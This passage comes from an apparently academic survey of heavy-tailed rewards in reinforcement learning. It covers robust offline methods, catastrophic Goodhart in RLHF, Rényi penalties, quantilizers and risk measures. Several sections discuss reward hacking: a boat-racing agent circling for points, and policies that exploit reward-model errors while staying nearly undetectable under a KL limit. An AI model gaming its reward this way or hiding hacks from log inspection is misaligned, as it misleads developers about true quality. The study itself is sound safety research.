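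$$\hat\pi(s) = \arg\max_a\; \mathcal{Q}_q\big(\hat Q_1(s,a), \dots, \hat Q_K(s,a)\big), \qquad q < 0.5.$$

The same $K$ estimates thus limit the influence of extreme rewards and show how uncertain each value is. If the errors in these estimates are independent and symmetric around zero, the lowest of five estimates is below the true value 97% of the time. Zhu and colleagues state a general theorem that the quantile is a lower bound, but its proof applies a probability inequality in the wrong direction. A corrected proof would only bound how far the quantile is likely to fall below the true value.

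ROAM uses the same idea to estimate the expected return of a given policy from a log. In one version, the main part of the error bound is proportional to

$$w\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)},$$

where $n$ is the number of entries, $\delta$ is the tolerated failure probability, and rewards have a finite moment of order $1+\epsilon$. The factor $w$ is the largest ratio between how often the policy meets a state and action and how often the log contains them. Poor coverage and heavy tails therefore make each other worse. If $w$ grows tenfold, keeping the same bound takes 100 times as much data when the variance is finite, and 1,000 times as much when $\epsilon = 0.5$.

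For their first tests, Zhu and colleagues recorded a nearly optimal cart-pole policy that took 5% of its actions at random, and added heavy-tailed noise to the rewards. With 100 recorded episodes, the standard method's root mean squared error was 1.5 to 30 times that of the ROAM methods. With 400 episodes, ROOM learned better policies than pessimistic bootstrapping, and P-ROOM learned better policies than ROOM. The improvement depended on taking the median of the $K$ estimates, since averaging them did not help.

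They then added similar noise to D4RL, a standard collection of logs from simulated robots. They used five parts and, for P-ROOM, the lowest of the five values. With sparse Q-learning as the base algorithm, the robust versions scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the original. The results were less consistent with implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from recorded actions to avoid extrapolation. Across nine logs, ROOM averaged 1.26 times the score of plain IQL, and P-ROOM averaged 1.22 times. P-ROOM made the largest gain, scoring 2.14 times as high as plain IQL on expert data for a hopping robot. On the three logs of a running robot, neither version changed the score by more than 4%.

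As in the tests of Heavy-DQN, the added noise was symmetric, so these experiments could not reveal the cost of ignoring a real prize.

### Corrupted logs

Errors in the log can also produce heavy tails, even when the rewards are bounded. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) added random noise to 30% of the entries in three D4RL logs, altering the states, actions, rewards or next states one at a time. They then tested the resulting policies in the original environment. IQL performed worst when the next states were altered. IQL's target for an entry is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $V$ is the estimated value of a state, and a false next state $s'$ can give $V$ an extreme value. Noise in the next states made the targets heavy-tailed, whereas noise in the rewards barely changed their distribution.

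Their fix, Robust IQL (RIQL), rescales the states, fits values with the Huber loss so that extreme targets have less influence, and uses a low quantile of several value estimates. The table compares it with IQL, with direct imitation of the recorded data, and with EDAC, a pessimistic method that uses many value networks. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert.

| Corruption | Imitation | EDAC | IQL | RIQL |
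|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, actions | 22.8 | 100.8 | 76.3 | 90.6 |
| Hopper, next states | 19.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 51.5 |
| Average of 12 settings | 23.7 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 60.0 |

Pessimistic value estimation can fail when the targets are heavy-tailed. Standard IQL trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. This helped against most kinds of data corruption, but it drove the estimated values down without limit when the recorded next states were corrupted.

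In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that corruption also gives the policy's distribution of actions a heavy tail, and that RIQL makes this worse. The heavy tail matters little if the agent always takes its most likely action, but an agent that continues to learn by exploring will waste time on bad actions. Their method, RPEX, makes the agent less likely to take actions that have both a low estimated value and a low probability under the policy. With corruption in both offline and online training, RPEX raised the average score after online training from 66.6 to 75.2. It helped least when the next states were corrupted.

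*Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that IQL and RIQL still lose much of their performance when the observations, or several elements of the data at once, are corrupted. It improves both by steering training towards solutions that still work well after small changes to the network's weights. No method is best in every setting. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaced 20% to 40% of the logged actions with random ones. Its new method did best at every level on a task with a robot arm and a cube, but in a maze an existing method, ReBRAC, did better until the share reached 40%.

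### What pessimism costs

Suppose the rare prize is 3,000, so the gamble is worth 1.5 on average, more than the safe action. In a log of 1,000 gambles with one win, the gamble's average return is 3. The bootstrap standard deviation is also about 3, so the penalized value is about −3, and the learner chooses the safe action. The table shows how often each rule would choose the gamble, given a log of 1,000 gambles.

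| Rule | Prize 1,500 (worth 0.75) | Prize 3,000 (worth 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 39% | 39% |
| Median of five parts | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Mean minus two standard deviations | 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Lowest of five parts | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 130,000 |

A pessimistic learner rejects both gambles, so it gains 0.25 per decision by avoiding the bad one and loses 0.5 by passing up the good one. The good gamble's penalized value would typically exceed 1 only after about 72,000 trials, which an offline learner cannot collect.

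Pessimism penalizes uncertainty about a policy's average return, and that uncertainty shrinks as the log grows. Like median-of-means, it is therefore not a preference for steady returns. With more than about 3.2 million rollouts of each policy, the penalized rule would typically prefer policy B, which has a rare return of 911, to the steady policy A.

An alternative is to let the agent resolve its uncertainty while it is in use. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The log covers only the first, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the learner never tries the second machine, however good it is. The paper's agent trains on many simulated environments that fit the log but differ in how often the second machine pays out. It learns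 to try the unknown machine briefly and then keep playing the better one. If ten tries are enough and the unknown machine pays out 10% of the time, the agent loses about 4 points over 100 rounds compared with always playing the first machine. If the unknown machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent gains about 40.

Learning by trial and error requires mistakes that the agent can survive and outcomes common enough to show up quickly. An agent would learn almost nothing in ten tries about a prize that occurs once in 2,000 attempts, and a delivery robot could destroy itself on a single try.

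NEUBAY, the full method of Ni and colleagues, set new best scores on seven of 33 standard logs, but the leading pessimistic methods had higher averages. On D4RL's 12 locomotion logs, the best of those methods averaged 83.6 and NEUBAY averaged 80.1. Adding a small penalty to NEUBAY hardly changed its average on these 12 logs, while the largest penalty reduced it to 57.4. But on one log for the hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues found that NEUBAY did best on poor data or data with moderately broad coverage, and worst on decent data with narrow coverage.

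Choosing the right amount of pessimism from the log alone remains difficult. Ni and colleagues, like their competitors, tuned their method by testing its policies in the real environment, which someone with only a log cannot do. Paster and colleagues point out that most offline benchmarks are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so high scores on them are weak evidence of how a method handles rare large rewards.

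## Reward errors in the tail

Policy B's rare return of 911 may be a scoring mistake. In the experiments with noisy rewards described so far, the noise was as likely to lower a score as to raise it. But an agent that searches for high scores will also find mistakes that raise its score. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, describes a program that was trained on a boat-racing game and maximized its score by circling to hit the same boost repeatedly, never finishing the race.

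The measured reward is a proxy for what the designer wants. We can write the proxy reward $U$ as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$:

$$U = V + X.$$

For language models, the proxy usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they prefer. Training a language model to score well on the reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model scores accurately. Whether the penalty works depends largely on the tail of $X$.

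### What a high score selects

Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores most answers correctly but gives one in 1,000 an undeserved bonus, regardless of quality. The bonus follows a Pareto distribution with $\alpha = 2$ and a minimum of 1. The table shows what happens if we keep only the answers that score above a threshold.

| Threshold | Kept answers with a bonus | Average quality of kept answers |
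|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 11% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 72% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.5 |
| 10 | almost all | 0.2 |

Selecting only the answers that score above a threshold raises their average quality until the threshold reaches about 3. At higher thresholds, their average quality falls back towards 0, the average for all answers. If every answer's score instead had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the answers scoring above 10 would have an average quality of about 5.1.

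Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain the difference by finding the most likely way for $V + X$ to reach a high total. If $V$ and $X$ are both standard normal, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times more likely to come from 3 + 3 than from 6 + 0. If their densities are instead proportional to $e^{-\sqrt{|x|}}$, a total of 100 is about 60 times more likely to come from 100 + 0 than from 50 + 50. With heavy tails, an extreme total therefore comes almost entirely from one variable, usually the one with the heavier tail.

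*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two versions of this for independent $V$ and $X$. If $X$ has a well-behaved heavy tail and the tail of $V$ is sufficiently lighter, the average of $V$ among outcomes with $U \ge t$ approaches its average over all outcomes as $t$ grows. If the tail of $X$ is lighter than every exponential and $V$ has no upper limit, this average grows without limit.

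They call the first case "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A commenter on the 2023 post objected that ending up where you started isn't really a catastrophe. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting" in machine learning, and that it is bad for a developer if alignment training leaves a model no better than before.

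### How little KL divergence an extreme reward can cost

RLHF does not discard answers below a threshold. It looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policy has an average proxy reward above any number you name and a KL divergence below any positive number you name.

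Their proof constructs such a policy. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the starting model's probability of a reward above $t$. The new policy raises this probability to $c/t$ and keeps the relative probabilities within each group, above and below $t$, unchanged. Since it receives more than $t$ with probability $c/t$, its average reward rises by at least about $c$. Its KL divergence from the starting model is

$$\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\ln\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}.$$

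The second term vanishes as $t$ grows. For a Pareto tail, $\bar F(t) = (x_m/t)^\alpha$, and the first term becomes

$$\frac{c}{t}\big[(\alpha-1)\ln t + \ln c - \alpha \ln x_m\big] \to 0.$$

For an exponential tail, $\bar F(t) = e^{-t}$, and it becomes

$$\frac{c}{t}\Big[t + \ln\frac{c}{t}\Big] \to c.$$

The table gives the KL divergence for $c = 10$, with a starting mean of 1 in both cases and $\alpha = 2$ for the Pareto.

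| $t$ | New chance of exceeding $t$ | KL, Pareto | KL, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.73 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.096 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.012 | 10.0 |

The average reward rises from 1 to about 21 in the Pareto case and to 11 in the exponential case. Any policy that reaches an average of 11 in the exponential case has a KL divergence of at least 7.6. For a normal reward, raising the mean by $m$ standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least $m^2/2$. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards have light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the mean.

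A small KL divergence also limits how much the true value $V$ can increase. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.012 behaves like the starting model in 999 out of 1,000 rollouts. It multiplies the average proxy reward by 21, but if $V$ is normal, it can raise the mean of $V$ by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

The theorem requires an agent that can choose which rollouts to make more likely. A language model can do this because it writes every word itself and the reward depends only on the finished text. The result therefore concerns errors that an agent can produce deliberately, and does not apply to the rare prize from the earlier sections, where no policy changes the gambler's odds of winning.

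Optimizing under a KL penalty works better when $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed. The best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the policy improves $V$ exactly as it would if there were no error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the average of $V$ grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches 0, if $V$ has no upper limit. This conclusion requires tails lighter than every exponential, a condition their theorem leaves out. For example, if $V$ is standard normal and $X$ is exponential with mean 1, the average proxy reward goes to infinity as $\beta$ falls to 1, while the average of $V$ rises only to 1.

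### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption. One commenter on the 2023 post gives the example of an expert who judges research proposals well until one of them contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The error is then largest where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds.

Reducing the reward error for only some answers can do harm. Kwa and colleagues describe an example in which an answer's true quality $V$ is standard normal, and the error in its score is normal with standard deviation 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from answers of middling quality with a large error. As the score threshold rises, the average $V$ of answers above it approaches 1. The paper gives this limit as 0, but the average is bounded in either case. If the error had a standard deviation of 2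 for all answers, the average would grow without limit.

Selection can also make the true value worse than it was at the start. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the strong form of Goodhart's law. In the weak form, further optimization is merely useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, construct an example of the strong form. The true value follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error has a Pareto tail and tends to be large when the true value is small. If the tail index is 2, outcomes that score above 100 have an average true value of about 0.0001. If the index is 3, which means a lighter tail, the average is about 0.000001. The average is lower with the lighter tail because a large error is then a stronger sign of a low true value.

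They also show that normally distributed values and errors are harmless, whatever their correlation, as long as the true value varies more than the error. Otherwise, normally distributed errors can cause harm too. For example, if the error has twice the standard deviation of the true value and a correlation of −0.75 with it, answers that score 10 have an average true value of −2.5.

A reward with a fixed upper limit can also fail. In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives two reasonable answers 49% of the time each and a poor one 2%. Their acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the poor answer has the highest proxy reward. As the KL penalty weakens, all the probability moves to the poor answer, and average acceptability falls from 0.74 to 0.4. The penalty still provides some resistance to this shift, because a policy that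 always gives the poor answer has a KL divergence of 3.9 from the original model.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values to estimate how heavy a tail is. The estimate should stabilize if the tail follows a power law.

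Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous. The Llama texts matter more because a language model's training starts from ordinary text.

A sample of 16,000 is too small to measure events much rarer than one in 16,000, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. At the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so higher scores may exist.

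Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that training too hard against a reward model eventually lowers the true reward. According to the results above, this should not happen when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think it probably happens because errors do depend on true value, and they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does. They also expect heavier tails where rewards come from real-world outcomes, such as trading profits. Clipping such rewards would remove the heavy tail but, as with the rare prize, it would also change the objective.

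### Would anyone notice?

A policy has to encounter extreme scores in training before it can learn to produce them, and scores large enough to change its behaviour should stand out in the logs. In the Pareto example with $t = 10{,}000$, a log of 100,000 rollouts from the finished policy would contain about 100 rewards above 10,000, compared with an original average of 1.

The theorem proves that nearly undetectable policies exist, but not that training would find them. In the same example, the starting model's reward exceeds 10,000 only once in 400 million rollouts, so ordinary training would probably never encounter such a reward. Rewards above 100 occur once in 40,000 rollouts, often enough that training could encounter them, but the policy that exploits them is easier to detect because it has a KL divergence of 0.73 and receives such a reward in one of every ten rollouts.

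The reply to this objection is that a future agent that had worked out how its reward is calculated could produce an extreme score on its first attempt, without any warning in the logs. A future agent might also improve itself on imagined situations, where people could not inspect the scores. Both possibilities are speculative, and neither describes how current reward models fail.

Kwa and colleagues say the outcome depends on how training proceeds. With an ordinary KL penalty, they expect reward and divergence to grow together, which may improve the true value. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, because the policy can then keep raising its proxy reward by making its hacks more extreme. To stay within the limit, it has to hack less often or make its other answers somewhat worse. Once the hacks supply most of the reward, worse answers elsewhere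 have less effect on the total.

### A penalty that notices rare changes

KL divergence misses the Pareto policy because it averages the logarithm of each change in probability. At $t = 10{,}000$, the policy makes the extreme answers 400,000 times more likely, but the logarithm of 400,000 is only 12.9, and the policy gives such answers once in 1,000 rollouts. Rényi divergence gives large ratios more weight. For an order $a > 1$, it is

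$$D_a(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{a-1}\ln \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q}\right)^{a}\right],$$

and it approaches KL divergence as $a$ approaches 1. The policy with a KL divergence of 0.012 has a Rényi divergence of 6.0 at order 2.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$ for some $\theta > 0$. This condition covers some heavy tails but not the lognormal or the Pareto. Hölder's inequality extends the guarantee to any reward with a finite moment of order $a/(a-1)$, where $a$ is the order of the divergence. A divergence of order 2 therefore requires a finite variance, while one of order 3 requires only a finite moment of order 1.5, which the Pareto with $\alpha = 2$ has.

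Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. A small reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger one, which they never used in training, stood in for the true value. Because open reward models appear light-tailed, they made the proxy heavy-tailed by raising each score's absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, but the answers keep the same ranking.

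With the KL penalty, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when heavy-tailed noise was added to the rewards, and in an experiment where the policy learned to exploit weaknesses in a reward model. In that experiment, the heavy tail arose without any artificial transformation.

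The comparison confounds the penalty's shape with its strength. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ throughout, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties were also stronger. A stronger KL penalty might have prevented some of the collapse. The comparison also used another reward model's score as the "true" value, and that model has its own errors.

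### Quantilizers

A stricter approach limits the probability ratio directly. In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The trusted distribution might describe what people would do in the agent's place. At $q = 1$ the agent imitates them, and as $q$ approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that people might take.

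The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let $D(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the trusted distribution and $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Restricting the choice to a fraction $q$ of the distribution can make an action at most $1/q$ times as likely, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. If $C(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that the proxy reward overlooks, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[C] = \sum_a Q(a)\,C(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[C].$$

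Suppose one in 100,000 trades made by humans earns a large profit but causes $1 million of damage to others, so the expected harm is $10 per trade. If that kind of trade has the highest proxy reward, a maximizer makes it every time and causes $1 million of damage per trade. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ makes it once in 1,000 trades, so its expected harm is $1,000 per trade, 100 times the human level.

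This quantilizer's KL divergence from the human traders is 4.6, almost 400 times that of the Pareto policy. Yet it makes no action more than 100 times as likely, while the Pareto policy makes some answers 400,000 times as likely. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't guarantee a small increase in the worst risks.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, stated in its announcement *New paper* (2015) that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit expected harm in this way. Carey shows that the guarantee holds if the proxy can overstate performance by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the proxy can understate performance without limit, either pure imitation or pure maximization has the better guarantee.

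The bound is only useful if the trusted behaviour is very safe, since a hundredfold increase in a one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster makes it 10%. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. For example, a disaster might require three unusual actions in a row, each of which people take 1% of the time, independently. People would cause it once in a million attempts, but an agent that quantilizes each step separately with $q = 0.01$ may take all three actions every time. Quantilizing over whole sequences with the same $q$ would keep the risk to at most one in 10,000, but the agent would then have to rank entire plans.

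A trusted distribution is also hard to obtain. In practice, it would be a model trained to imitate trusted people, and such a model gives some probability to things they would never do. If it assigns 0.1% to such an action, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may take it 10% of the time. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove a related result for KL penalties. In situations it has never seen, an ideal imitator has to give some probability to many different behaviors. An agent can therefore find policies there that earn nearly the maximum reward at a small KL divergence from the imitator, however safe the people were. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly. The paper proposes an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet run that method at a useful scale.

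A contributor to the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought describes training a quantilizer as an open problem. A simpler method is to sample. An agent can draw 1,000 actions from the trusted distribution and pick at random among the ten with the highest scores, which makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under that distribution. This requires 1,000 samples for every decision.

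Carey tested approximate quantilizers, networks trained to imitate only the top fraction $q$ of human demonstrations, ranked by proxy reward, in three games with deliberately flawed proxies. In one game, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, so ordinary reinforcement learning trained it to lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games. However, only the quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ in the hopping task clearly beat plain imitation. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, one of which was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

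In games with random outcomes, ranking recorded demonstrations by score favours lucky players, as imitating successes does. Taylor's definition avoids this by ranking actions by expected proxy reward, but the agent then needs a reliable estimate of that expectation.

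## How risk aversion and distribution shift are linked

A quantilizer limits how much more likely an agent can make any action, and a similar limit can describe how far the world may change. If a designer assumes that no outcome will become more than ten times as likely, a policy's worst possible average return is its CVaR at the 10% level under the original conditions. Training against bad luck therefore protects against changed conditions, as long as the changes only make familiar outcomes more or less common.

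### The fragility of rare prizes

Suppose policy A always returns 1, while policy B returns 1,000 with probability 0.002 and 0 otherwise. B's expected return is 2. If the probability of the large return falls by 0.001, B's expected return drops to 1, the same as A's. The change would also be hard to detect. In 1,000 rollouts, B produces an average of two large returns before the change and one after it, and the probability of seeing none rises only from 14% to 37%.

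When returns cannot fall below 0, the most damaging way to shift 0.1% of the probability is to move it from the best outcomes to 0. The expected return then falls by the amount that the best 0.1% of rollouts contributed.

| Returns | Largest loss from moving 0.001 of probability |
|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.1% of the mean |
| Exponential | 0.8% |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 3.2% |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 46% |
| Policy B | 50% |

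A policy's fragility depends on how much of its average return comes from the rarest outcomes, so a heavy tail alone does not make it fragile. Such a shift only slightly lowers the mean of the Pareto here, even though its variance is infinite, but it halves the mean of B's returns, which have an upper limit.

### The standard bound

The usual theoretical guarantee ignores how often large rewards occur. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, compare the expected discounted return of one policy in two environments with slightly different transitions. Let $d$ be the most probability that moves at any step, and suppose all rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$. If the rewards themselves stay the same, the standard bound on the change in expected return is

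$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma\, d}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This bound can exceed any possible loss. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 100, but the bound for $d = 0.05$ is 495. It counts the same probability as lost again at every step. Lobel and Parr correct this and prove the best possible bound,

$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{r_{\max}\,\gamma\, d}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma d)},$$

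which gives 83 in the example. The worst case is an agent that used to earn 1 at every step forever and now has a 5% chance per step of entering a state that never pays again. A policy that was optimal in training can fall short of the best policy for the new conditions by at most twice the bound.

Both bounds are proportional to the largest reward. If an agent plays B's lottery at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$, its expected return is about 200, and lowering the chance of the prize by 0.001 reduces this by about 100, but the improved bound allows a loss of up to 9,000. If rewards have no upper limit, the bound is infinite, even for the Pareto returns in the table. A more useful guarantee must account for the whole distribution of returns, as risk measures do.

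### Entropic risk

The entropic risk of a return $X$ with distribution $P$ is

$$\rho_\theta(X) = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\theta X}\big], \qquad \theta > 0.$$

A higher entropic risk is better here, despite the name. The exponential gives low returns more weight, and a larger $\theta$ means more caution. As $\theta$ approaches 0, the entropic risk approaches the expected return.

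With $\theta = 0.01$, policy A has a value of 1, because its return never varies. For policy B,

$$\rho_{0.01} = -100\,\ln\big(0.998 + 0.002\,e^{-10}\big) \approx 0.20.$$

Raising the prize to a billion would hardly change B's value, because the logarithm's argument cannot fall below 0.998. A has the higher value whenever $\theta$ is above about 0.0016.

Noorani, Mavridis and Baras (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria*, note that for small $\theta$, the entropic risk is approximately the mean minus $\theta/2$ times the variance. This approximation fails for rare prizes. At $\theta = 0.01$, it would give B a value of about −8, although B never returns less than 0.

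The link to distribution shift comes from a second way of writing the same quantity, its dual form:

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \frac{1}{\theta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}.$$

Imagine an adversary who picks a new distribution $Q$ to make the average return as low as possible, but pays a penalty for moving away from $P$. To find the best choice, define

$$Q^*(x) = \frac{P(x)\,e^{-\theta x}}{\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\theta X}]}.$$

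Substituting this into the KL divergence gives, for every $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] + \frac{1}{\theta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \rho_\theta(X) + \frac{1}{\theta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary reaches the minimum, $\rho_\theta(X)$, by choosing $Q = Q^*$. RLHF uses the same calculation with the sign reversed, because it shifts probability towards high scores, while the adversary shifts it towards low returns.

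At $\theta = 0.01$, the adversary cuts B's chance of winning from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 11 million. This shift has a KL divergence of only 0.002, which is penalized at 100 points per unit, and that penalty makes up almost all of B's value of 0.20. The adversary has no effect on A.

The dual form also guarantees that, after any shift to a distribution $Q$, the average return is at least $\rho_\theta(X) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)/\theta$. Halving B's chance of winning gives a KL divergence of 0.00031, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.17 at $\theta = 0.01$ and 0.96 at $\theta = 0.001$. The true average after the shift is 1, and the guarantee is close to it only if $\theta$ suits the size of the shift.

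Noorani and colleagues use this result to bound the chance of a bad rollout after a shift, but the bound depends on the largest possible return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 100, the entropic risk at $\theta = 0.1$ is 80, and the shift has a KL divergence of 0.1. The chance of a return of 50 or less is then at most 42%. If returns could reach 1,000 and the entropic risk were the same, the bound would be 97%.

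### Conditional value at risk

For CVaR at level $\alpha$, which averages the worst fraction $\alpha$ of rollouts, the dual form puts a fixed limit on the shift instead of a price:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[X] \;:\; Q(x) \le \frac{P(x)}{\alpha}\ \text{for every outcome } x\Big\}.$$

An adversary under this limit should make the worst outcome as likely as the limit allows, then do the same for the next worst, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution is the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the original, with every probability multiplied by $1/\alpha$, so its average is the CVaR.

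| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 1 | 2 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.001 | 1 | 1.27 |
| Entropic risk, θ = 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 |
| CVaR, α = 0.999 | 1 | 1.001 |
| CVaR, α = 0.998 or lower | 1 | 0 |

The constraint limits how much the adversary can raise an outcome's probability, but the adversary can lower it by any amount, even to zero. The adversary can remove B's prize completely by making the no-prize outcome just 1.002 times as likely, so even a very mild level of CVaR gives B a value of 0.

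A policy that risks a rare disaster can keep its lead under a much larger shift than the change of one part in a thousand that eliminates B's lead. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can raise the delivery robot's chance of destruction on a single direct trip from 1% to 10%, and the direct route still averages 81 points, compared with 80 for the safe route.

A third measure, the entropic value at risk, limits the KL divergence of the shift to $-\ln\alpha$. It gives B a value of 0 at the same levels as CVaR.

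### A budget for the whole rollout

In a sequential task, the world can change at every step. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, describe the shift by the factors $w_1, \dots, w_T$ by which it multiplies the probabilities of the transitions in a rollout. They show that the CVaR of the total return is the worst expected return when

$$w_1 w_2 \cdots w_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha} \quad \text{for every rollout.}$$

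This is because a rollout's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the product of the adversary's factors is how many times as likely the whole rollout becomes. The limit on this product is therefore the same as the limit in the dual form of CVaR, with rollouts as the outcomes. The adversary can divide the allowed increase among the steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$, it can make one transition ten times as likely, or each of 100 transitions about 2.3% more likely.

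Each factor generally has to depend on the whole history, as Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, although Chow and colleagues write it as if it depended only on the current and previous states. For example, suppose three fair coin tosses pay 1 for each head, and the state shows only the latest toss. The worst half of the sequences have at most one head, and their average payoff is 0.75. To produce this average, the adversary has to rule out a head on the third toss after head–tail but leave the third toss fair after tail–tail, even though the state is "tail" in both cases.

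A budget for the whole rollout suits a single misfortune better than a lasting change. If the crowd becomes twice as dangerous, the robot's risk rises from 1% to 2% on every direct trip. No rollout becomes more than twice as likely, because a rollout can include at most one fatal trip. The CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, about 2,700 points, is therefore a valid lower bound on the new expected return, but it is well below the actual value of about 4,410.

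In the coin-toss game, a small permanent change in the odds exceeds any reasonable budget. If the chance of heads falls from 50% to 45%, each tail becomes 1.1 times as likely. After 1,000 rounds, a sequence typical of the new odds is about 150 times as likely as it was under the old odds, and an all-tails sequence is about 10⁴¹ times as likely.

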